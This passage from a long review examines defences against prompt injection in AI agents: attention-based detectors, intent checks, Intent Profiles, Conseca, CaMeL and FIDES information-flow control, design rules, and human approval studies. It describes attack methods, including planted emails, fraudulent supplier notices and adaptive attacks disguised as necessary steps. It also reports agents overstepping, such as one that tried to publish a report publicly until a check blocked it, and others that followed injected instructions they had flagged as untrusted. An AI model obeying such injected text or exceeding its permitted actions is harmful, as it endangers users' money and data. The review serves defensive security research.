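- An aligned instruction supports the task. For example, a grammar tool might advise a writing assistant to use the active voice.
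- Plain data contains no relevant instruction.

Most detectors put the first two classes together and would flag the grammar tool's advice.

AlignSentinel reads the attention weights in the agent's own model. For every pair of one token from the tool result and one token from the user's request, it records the weight in each attention head of each layer. With L layers and H heads per layer, each pair gives a list of L × H numbers. If the tool result x has |x| tokens and the request s has |s| tokens, the simplest version averages the lists:

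average = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the list for token i of the result and token j of the request. A small neural network then assigns the average to one of the three classes. A more accurate version transforms each list before averaging, so that a strong signal in a few tokens is less likely to disappear.

This second version flagged about 1% of harmless tool results and missed 2% to 3% of misaligned ones, depending on which of three open models it used. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 70% of misaligned results in each of the eight subject areas. With Qwen3-8B, AlignSentinel stayed accurate when Jia, Wang and colleagues trained it on four of the areas and tested it on the other four.

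The distinction between aligned and misaligned instructions is useful, but the test examples made it unusually clear-cut. GPT-4o wrote them, and the misaligned ones deliberately redirect the agent away from the user's task. A fraudulent notice would count as aligned because it supports the task of paying the supplier. Like Attention Tracker, AlignSentinel needs access to the internals of the agent's model.

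### Training the agent to check its own actions

The checks described so far run outside the agent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a defense that instead trains the agent to reason about the user's request before each action. The paper reports the same tests as the group's PIPETTE paper.

The agent's reasoning must point out anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect the agent, and show that the next tool calls follow from the user's request alone, not from instructions in the data. During training, the agent earns rewards for refusing the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and producing reasoning that a judge model rates as meeting both conditions.

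In a preliminary experiment on Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar static attacks still succeeded 19.6% of the time on average after ordinary training on attacks. Adding the reasoning lowered this to 4.2%. Against one adaptive attack, it lowered the success rate from 40% to 27.5%, which is still much too high.

The full method did better. For each of two models, He et al. ran six adaptive attacks on 40 vulnerable AgentDojo cases, or 240 trials per model.

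| Defence | Qwen3-4B: successful attacks | Llama 3.1 8B: successful attacks | Qwen3-4B: user tasks completed under these attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 (32.1%) | 34 (14.2%) | 57.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 30 (12.5%) | 12 (5.0%) | 69.2% |
| Reasoning-enabled task alignment | 7 (2.9%) | 9 (3.75%) | 55.8% |

The improvement over Meta-SecAlign is large for Qwen but only three attacks for Llama, and the Qwen agent completed fewer of its users' tasks. The attacker models were also small, which limits what can be concluded from these rates.

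He et al. found two patterns in the remaining failures. Sometimes the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. The reward for security depended on the outcome of the whole run, so training didn't directly check whether each action matched the reasoning before it. In other cases the agent refused to use data that the task required. The second condition encourages such refusals if the agent applies it too literally. For example, a request to pay a bill doesn't contain the amount, so the agent has to take it from the bill.

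### Intent Profiles

A user's request isn't always a good standard. The user may be mistaken, or may want an agent to do something its owner never intended. In November 2026, Copty and colleagues at Microsoft proposed comparing an agent's behaviour with an Intent Profile, a structured description of what the agent is for. They draw it from three sources:

- Organisational intent covers company policy, compliance and acceptable use.
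- Role intent covers the responsibilities, workflows and limits of the job the agent does.
- Developer intent covers the agent's instructions, tools and expected workflows.

The sources rank in that order. A lower source can add detail on points a higher one doesn't cover, but can't permit something a higher one prohibits. If company policy bans sending salary data outside the company, a developer's instruction to email reports to an outside accountant can't override the ban. The check compares the user's request with the profile, just as it does a tool result, and doesn't count the request as one of the sources.

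A language model turns the three sources into a profile with five parts: the agent's mission, its permitted work, rules for its tools, rules for its data, and a list of prohibited behaviour with instructions on when to refuse or escalate. Copty and colleagues say that an agent run preserves intent if

C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1 for every step t

where aₜ is the agent's behaviour at that step, hₜ is the context and P is the profile. C is 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't. The definition is precise about everything except how to decide C, and in practice another language model makes that judgment.

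#### Sorting requests into four classes

The benchmark has 887 samples across 35 agents, in four classes. Benign requests fit the agent's profile. Out-of-scope requests don't fit it but are innocent, like asking a travel assistant for legal advice. Abusive requests deliberately use the agent for something else, and malicious requests have an explicit attack objective. The right class depends on the agent. For example, analysing an injected instruction is normal work for a security agent, but a travel assistant shouldn't follow it.

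Copty and colleagues chose each sample's class before GPT-5.4 wrote the text. They generated 1,000 samples, removed 11 that failed automatic checks, and removed another 102 that, in a second model's judgment, didn't clearly fit the intended class or another part of the design. They reviewed 100 of the remaining samples by hand and found 98 correctly labelled.

They measured classifiers by macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the four classes. F1 combines precision, the share of samples given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of samples in the class that receive it:

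F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All three versions in the table use DeepSeek-V4-Pro and read the same requests, conversation histories and tool results.

| Information about the agent | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% | 43% |
| Original policies and settings | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% | 45% |
| Intent Profile | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% | 79% |

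The profile raised macro-F1 from 45% to 79%, although all of its information was already in the original policies and settings. Its structure apparently made the relevant limits much easier for the classifier to apply.

Half of that gain comes from out-of-scope requests, which aren't attacks. The gain on malicious samples is smaller but substantial. The task is probably easier in the benchmark than in a real company, because the second model removed unclear samples and the policies were short, synthetic summaries.

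#### Finding hijacked runs

The second experiment used 10,536 recorded AgentDojo runs by an undefended GPT-4o agent. The attacker succeeded in 2,480 of them. Monitors scored each completed run on how likely it was that the agent had done what the attacker wanted. AUROC, here the chance that a run where the attacker succeeded scores higher than one of the others, was 0.949 for a monitor given the Intent Profile, 0.909 for AlignmentCheck, 0.897 for a monitor given the agent's raw settings and 0.843 for one given no information about the agent.

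At a fixed threshold of 0.5, AlignmentCheck looks better, with 95.9% precision and 91.2% recall, compared with 75.9% and 93.3% for the profile-based monitor. Out of 2,480 hijacked runs, the profile-based monitor would catch about 50 more than AlignmentCheck but raise roughly 730 false alarms instead of 100. Copty and colleagues report that the profile-based monitor does better at most thresholds, including those with few false alarms, so 0.5 may be a poor choice for it.

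The AUROC gap may matter little to an operator. At the 0.5 threshold, AlignmentCheck flagged 91.2% of the hijacked runs and correctly passed about 98.8% of the others. Every run it flagged scored higher than every run it passed, so it correctly ranked at least 0.912 × 0.988, or 90%, of the pairs that match a hijacked run with one that wasn't. Ordering the remaining pairs at random would have given it an AUROC of about 0.95, the same as the profile-based monitor's. The reported figure is lower because AlignmentCheck scored most of the hijacked runs it missed below the runs it correctly passed. Both groups fall below the threshold, so their order doesn't change which runs an operator using it would flag.

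Besides a purpose, the profile for AgentDojo included rules on how far to trust tool results and where the arguments of a tool call may come from. Those rules may account for some of the improvement. Because this monitor reads completed runs, it can report a fraudulent payment but can't stop it.

Copty and colleagues also used profiles to rewrite or block inputs that don't fit, before the agent acts on them. In simulated runs, this method handled 85% of cases correctly on average across the four classes, compared with 78% for DataFilter, a published tool that strips injected text. But the two tools did equally well on malicious inputs, at 66%, so the whole advantage came from the other classes, mostly from out-of-scope requests.

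### Conseca

An Intent Profile stays the same until the company changes its policies or the agent's settings. Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), instead generates a new policy for each request. It gives a language model the user's request, tool descriptions and trusted context, such as the date, the user's name and known email addresses. The model writes limits on each tool, with a reason for each limit, and ordinary code enforces them.

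If the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets it send messages only from the user's account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy forbids deletion because the task doesn't require it. The model that writes the policy never reads the emails, so an instruction inside one can't loosen the limits. Progent also starts with a policy based on the user's request, but it can propose changes to that policy after reading tool results.

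Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and zero with a fixed policy that blocked all changes.

In one test of Conseca, a planted email contained an instruction to forward messages about security problems to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test is a good demonstration of a rule that depends on purpose, but one planted email is weak evidence of how often Conseca would stop real attacks.

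*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that Conseca assumes the policy-writing model is safe, and that a compromised agent could look for harmful actions the policy still allows. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that the policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user, social norms and the task. As a partial answer, they say a person can read the stated reasons and approve the policy before the agent starts. That works for occasional important tasks, but few people would read a new policy for every request.

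### When the user says "do what the email asks"

All the checks that rely on the user's request have trouble when the user lets someone else decide what the agent should do. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation of Conseca and give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. A policy written without reading the email can't predict which actions it will require, so the policy must either be broad enough to cover whatever the manager might want or block legitimate work.

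Task Shield reads the document, but this creates a different problem if an attacker can add to it. Jia and colleagues discuss a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list that includes paying an electricity bill and buying groceries. Both items contribute to the request because the user authorised the whole list. A line added by an attacker would contribute in the same way.

Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user, or cleaning tool results so that the policy writer can safely see more of them. Asking works if the question includes details that could help the user notice a fraud, such as "Your list includes a payment of £900 to a new account", instead of only requesting permission to continue.

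An Intent Profile helps in a different way, because the company's limits still apply when the user delegates a decision. An accounts assistant shouldn't send the staff list to a stranger, even if the user has told it to do everything in an email. But the profile won't help if the email contains a request for payment, since making payments is the assistant's job.

### When an injected step looks necessary

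Intent checks work best when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task. A request to summarise a web page doesn't require a bank transfer, and a capable model should notice that. An attack is much harder to catch if it changes a detail of something the agent has to do anyway, such as the hotel it books or the account it pays. The refund attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues worked this way.

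Relevance is the wrong test for such cases. A false account number is as relevant to paying the supplier as the true one, so both would score near 1, and lowering Task Shield's tolerance wouldn't help.

Rules about which source may set each argument, like those in the profile for AgentDojo, would work better. A rule that an email can't change the approved list of accounts would catch the fraud, but ordinary code could enforce it without judging intent. Wang and colleagues advise writing more precise system prompts, which is a similar approach. A language model can still help by finding the decisions that need such a rule.

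### When the profile is incomplete

Copty and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the policies behind a profile, but not that the policies are complete or consistent. Real policies are spread across many documents, and some rules exist only as habits. For example, staff may all know to phone a supplier before changing its bank details, even if nobody has written the rule down.

If the profile doesn't cover such changes, the check must either treat anything unlisted as out of scope, which would stop genuine work, or infer from the agent's general purpose that updating a supplier's record is acceptable, which would let the fraudulent notice through. A wrong or missing rule in the profile also affects every later decision, whereas a poor Conseca policy affects only one task.

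A company has to create the profile only once per agent and update it when the policies or settings change. Copty and colleagues make this point about computing requirements, but it also makes careful human review practical. A finance manager could spend an hour on the profile of an agent that handles thousands of invoices. That review seems well worth doing, because the detection experiments don't show how often the extracting model leaves out an important rule.

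### When an attacker misleads the judge

A language model that judges an email has to read it, so the email might influence the judge as well as the agent. One defense, used in PromptSleuth, is to put the checker's own instructions in the system prompt and tell the model to treat everything else as data. This is sensible, but injections overcome the same kind of separation in ordinary agents.

GPT-4.1 was easy to hijack as an agent, but Shi and colleagues found that the same model detected nearly all of the same injections when asked to look for them. A model can evidently recognise an attack that it would otherwise follow, so a vulnerable model isn't necessarily a useless judge.

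They also tested PromptArmor against an automated attacker that wrote new templates using feedback on its successes. Its five best templates succeeded in 0.34% of cases with PromptArmor running. But those templates worked only 37% of the time on an undefended agent, compared with 70% for templates developed without PromptArmor. The search may have found weak attacks because PromptArmor is strong, or because the search was too limited. Jia, Wang and colleagues gave their attacker 50 steps of optimisation per sample. The optimisation made AlignSentinel miss slightly more attacks, but it also made those attacks much less effective against the model.

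Both tests are more informative than a fixed list of attacks, but neither is as demanding as the test by Nasr and colleagues, which allowed 800 attempts per scenario. The AgentDojo attacks in the Intent Profile and Task Shield experiments were all static.

Conseca avoids the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy, but that model then has less information about the task. A judge that reads everything can recognize an unusual step as legitimate, but a false explanation can also lead it to accept a harmful one. Judges also make mistakes when no attacker is misleading them, as when Shaw's model judge blocked legitimate calls.

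### What text can't confirm

Even a perfect judge of meaning would need facts that aren't in the conversation. For the supplier's notice, the relevant questions have different kinds of answer:

| Question | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|
| Does the change relate to paying the supplier? | The user's request and the notice |
| Is updating supplier records part of the agent's job? | The Intent Profile |
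| Did the notice come from the supplier's mail system? | Verification by the receiving mail system |
| Does the supplier own the new account? | A call to the number already on file, or the bank |
| Did the supplier do the work it is billing for? | A delivery record or a member of staff |

Intent checks can resolve the first two questions, sometimes very well. Their answers to the others are guesses based on the notice's wording, so they have the same minimum error as any other check that uses only the text.

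The four classes in Copty and colleagues' benchmark have the same limit. The benchmark defines a request as benign if it fits the profile and has no explicit attack objective. A well-written fraudulent notice fits the profile and states no such objective, so a classifier that applies this definition correctly would label it benign.

If the company requires a phone call before any change of bank details, an intent check could match the notice to this rule and look for confirmation of the call. But if the check accepts the email itself as confirmation, an attacker could pass it by writing that a colleague has already phoned.

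## Where does the remaining gap do harm, and what limits it?

Some fraudulent notices will get past every check that examines only the text. The harm then depends on what the agent can do, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how soon somebody notices.

### Four kinds of agent

| Agent | What an attacker can affect | Can people undo the harm? | When they are likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
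| Summariser without tools | What its user reads | Usually, if the user hasn't acted on it | Perhaps never, if the summary looks normal |
| Email assistant with private data | Private messages, and who receives them | Not after a leak | Perhaps only when someone uses the data |
| Coding agent | Files, commands and sometimes live systems | Often for code, rarely for leaked secrets | Quickly if something breaks, much later if nothing does |
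| Payments agent | Money | Sometimes, if the bank acts fast | When the real supplier asks for its money |

A summariser can't send or delete anything, but people act on what it writes. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that an outsider could make a digital bank's assistant show a customer a highly credible phishing message. Customers probably trust a message in their bank's own app more than a stranger's email.

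The possible harm varies most with coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A single coding agent may be able to do all three. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. This seems to have been the agent's own mistake, but an attacker could use the same access through an injected instruction.

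*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments, which usually can't be reversed.

An attack success rate doesn't show these differences because it counts a false sentence the same as a stolen database. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also scores each successful attack by the tool it used, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data. In a simulation where the model obeyed every injection, attacks succeeded in 23.1% of episodes with the strictest policy checker in place, but the average harm was 0.69 out of 10. That average is consistent with every successful attack being a file write, since 23.1% of 3 is 0.69.

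That score may be too low. When the researchers ran two real models behind the same checker, the only attack that got through was a false report about pressure. A 3 seems reasonable for a bad draft, but not for falsely telling a plant's operators that the pressure is normal. The paper acknowledges that its scores depend on the tool and ignore the content.

### From source to sink

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to find dangerous combinations of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as a payment tool. An engineer lists both, traces which sources can reach which sinks, and removes or guards those routes, without having to decide whether a particular email is an attack.

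Links are a sink that is easy to overlook. When an agent opens one, it sends the full web address to the site, and the address can contain data. OpenAI's help page gives the harmless example of a car search link that tells the search service the user lives in London. An attacker could collect private data the same way, and the user might not notice, because an agent can load a page or image in the background.

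OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on this route called Safe Url. A separate crawler records the addresses it finds on the public web, without access to any user's conversations. Before the agent loads an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the record. If the address is there, it existed independently of the conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's data. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the link.

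A list of trusted sites would be simpler, but a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one. Such a list would also trigger many warnings about ordinary sites, and OpenAI worries that people would learn to click through them. Safe Url covers only data that leaks through a URL. It doesn't establish that a page is truthful or free of injected instructions, and it doesn't prevent a payment to the wrong account.

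OpenAI likens detecting a well-made injection to detecting a lie. It compares an agent with a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and succeed, so the employer sets rules, and software caps how much the worker can refund to any one customer. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a human would have in the same job.

The comparison works well for money, which software can count, but less well for information, because a single leaked sentence can do as much damage as a whole file. Agents also operate at a different scale. A worker deals with one customer at a time, but a company can run thousands of copies of an agent, and a story that deceives one copy may deceive them all. The company would then need to cap the day's total refunds as well as each customer's.

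### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb apply source-sink analysis to a whole agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data

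An attacker can easily trick an agent into sending out private data if the agent can access that data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. Willison distrusts products that advertise 95% detection, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". He points out that vendors fixed almost all of the data leaks he has collected, usually by blocking the route the data took out. However, a user who connects tools from different suppliers can give an agent the same three capabilities without any vendor knowing.

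The trifecta is about theft of data, so it doesn't cover a fraudulent payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it with a broader rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

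If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. It needs supervision at least, through human approval or some other reliable validation.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, it could work without sensitive data, or it could send email only if the recipient is trusted or a person checks the draft first. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

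The accounts assistant has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails, has access to the company's money and makes payments. It therefore needs supervision under Meta's rule.

The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but its categories are broad. An agent with only [A] and [C] is safe only if it can't change anything important, so its safety depends on how carefully the developer defines "sensitive". Meta also says that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in an agent's answer, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without checking it.

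### How CaMeL and FIDES restrict untrusted data

An agent that needs all three properties can still keep untrusted data away from particular decisions. CaMeL, released in 2025, does this with two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values, such as an amount or a date, from the untrusted text. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools. An injected instruction can reach the quarantined model, but that model cannot give instructions to the planning model.

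This protects the plan but not the data. If the plan is to email a file to an address found in a document, an attacker can change the address. CaMeL tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that simply permits email, where a plausible message could still leak sensitive data. It also warns that features CaMeL inherits from Python make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a plan language designed for security.

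FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses labels in a similar way. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Labels follow the data. A result that uses any untrusted input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

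Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One permits a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The other lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The first policy would soon stop an agent from working if it applied to everything the agent reads, because one untrusted email in the context makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives a variable's name instead of its contents and can pass the name to another tool, so the agent can forward an email that the planning model has never read.

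If the agent's plan depends on what an email contains, an isolated model can read the email and return an answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little for an account number or a new instruction, so a policy might accept it. But one bit can still be enough for an attacker, such as a fraudster who only needs the model to answer yes when asked whether an invoice is genuine.

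The two systems are well suited to the supplier's notice. A policy could require the account number to come from a trusted source while letting the amount come from the bill, up to a limit. The number in the email would carry an untrusted label, so the agent couldn't put it in the supplier's record. A genuine new number would carry the same label, so someone would have to confirm it. A false invoice from an approved supplier would still get through.

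With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Costa and colleagues say it controls only direct flows of data, so an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data from its choices.

### The June 2026 review

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that enforce security outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and Conseca. These systems mostly control actions well, but they are weaker at keeping information confidential and weakest against indirect leaks. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent,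 and used almost three times as many tokens. CaMeL and FIDES also require developers to rebuild the agent, whereas Progent can be added to an existing one.

The review identifies several problems that these systems leave open even if they work as designed:

- Somebody has to label the data correctly. If a user pastes in text from a stranger, the system will treat it as the user's own.
- Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding any meeting request in an email to a calendar. Developers usually solve this by asking the user to approve the action.
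- Controls on actions do nothing about a misleading summary.

Narisetty and colleagues also distrust the published success rates because most come from static tests. Attacks on detectors also had near-zero success rates in such tests until Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks. A rule in code should be harder to bypass than a detector because the attacker has to reach their goal through permitted actions or corrupt the rule itself. But the review found no standard, independent adaptive test of these systems.

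Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, using a model with 7 billion parameters and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. The adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a necessary step to get the model that updates Progent's policy to permit it. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent when the attack was adaptive.

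The adaptive attack may have done worse because the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, though, its success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. That increase is larger than either of the standard deviations Narisetty and colleagues report, although they dismiss it as within one. But it amounts to about 8 successes in 216 trials instead of 4, which is too few to establish much. Progent's drawbacks are clearer. Under the standard attack, it reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45% to 27%, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls.

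No attack succeeded in the office workspace, even without a defence. In the run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the user had only asked a question about a calendar, and the agent read the injected instruction and ignored it. In banking and Slack, where tasks often involved taking an action, the agent could take the injected action alongside its own. Agents that only read may therefore be harder to hijack as well as less dangerous when hijacked, although results from one small model are weak evidence for that.

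### Fewer successes or smaller losses

A company can reduce its losses by catching more attacks or by making each success cheaper:

expected loss = number of attacks × miss rate × loss per success

Suppose 50 fraudsters a year target a payments agent, its checks miss 10% of attempts, and each success costs £20,000. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. The company could buy a detector that halves the miss rate, or it could stop the agent from paying more than £5,000 in total to any newly changed account until someone confirms it.

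The last column of the table assumes that each fraudster makes up to ten independent attempts and stops after one success. Each fraudster's chance of success is then 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with the old detector and 40% with the new one.

| Change | Expected loss, one attempt each | Expected loss, up to ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | £651,000 |
| Miss rate halved | £50,000 | £401,000 |
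| Loss capped at £5,000 | £25,000 | £163,000 |
| Both | £12,500 | £100,000 |

Halving the miss rate cuts losses by half if each fraudster tries once, but by only 38% if they keep trying. The cap cuts losses by 75% either way, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of the miss rate, which may come from a static test.

In the formula, halving the loss per success has the same effect as halving the number of successes. A cap works better here because it can easily be set far below the usual loss. If a typical fraud cost £4,000, the same cap would save nothing, and the better detector would be the only useful choice. The cap also delays genuine large payments to new accounts. The harm from leaked data is harder to limit, because no cap applies once a file has left. The nearest equivalent is to give the agent access to fewer files.

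### Asking a person

Meta's rule, Safe Url and CaMeL all fall back on human confirmation in some cases. A person can catch a wrong action that every automatic check allows, especially if they know something that isn't in the text. For example, a clerk might remember that a supplier has just closed, or phone a supplier to ask about its new account.

People often don't use that advantage. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at one point a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

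Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers had no stake in the test environment, and people may take more care with their own systems. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier might do much worse on a request that looks ordinary, such as one to update a supplier's details. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

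In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some of these rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but people evidently do object when they understand and care about what they are asked to approve.

People also miss attacks because they delegate work to get it finished. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes how the user's main question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?". In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

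Sometimes a permission prompt doesn't contain the information that a careful person would need to decide whether to approve the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the report's history reveals the problem.

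They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
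| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence probably helped too, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the shortest, and people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in practice, where unsafe requests are rare and people don't expect them.

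An attacker who controls the agent can also keep asking for approval. In the simulation from *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, human approval with no policy checker behind it eventually let through a severe action in every episode. When the system automatically denied all requests after the first, this happened in 17.3% of episodes. A formula with assumed error rates stood in for the human reviewer, so the exact figures mean little, but limiting repeated requests clearly helped.

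Companies can also test whether their reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors, splitting long tasks between shifts, and watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. A reviewer who misses a planted error could take a break or get more training.

For the supplier's notice, a prompt that only says "Update bank details?" makes it easy for the clerk to approve the change out of habit. A better prompt would show the old and new account numbers side by side, say that the new one came from an email, and give the supplier's phone number already on file. The clerk could still approve the change without calling. The company could reduce that risk by having a second employee make the call and record whom they spoke to before the software releases the first payment.
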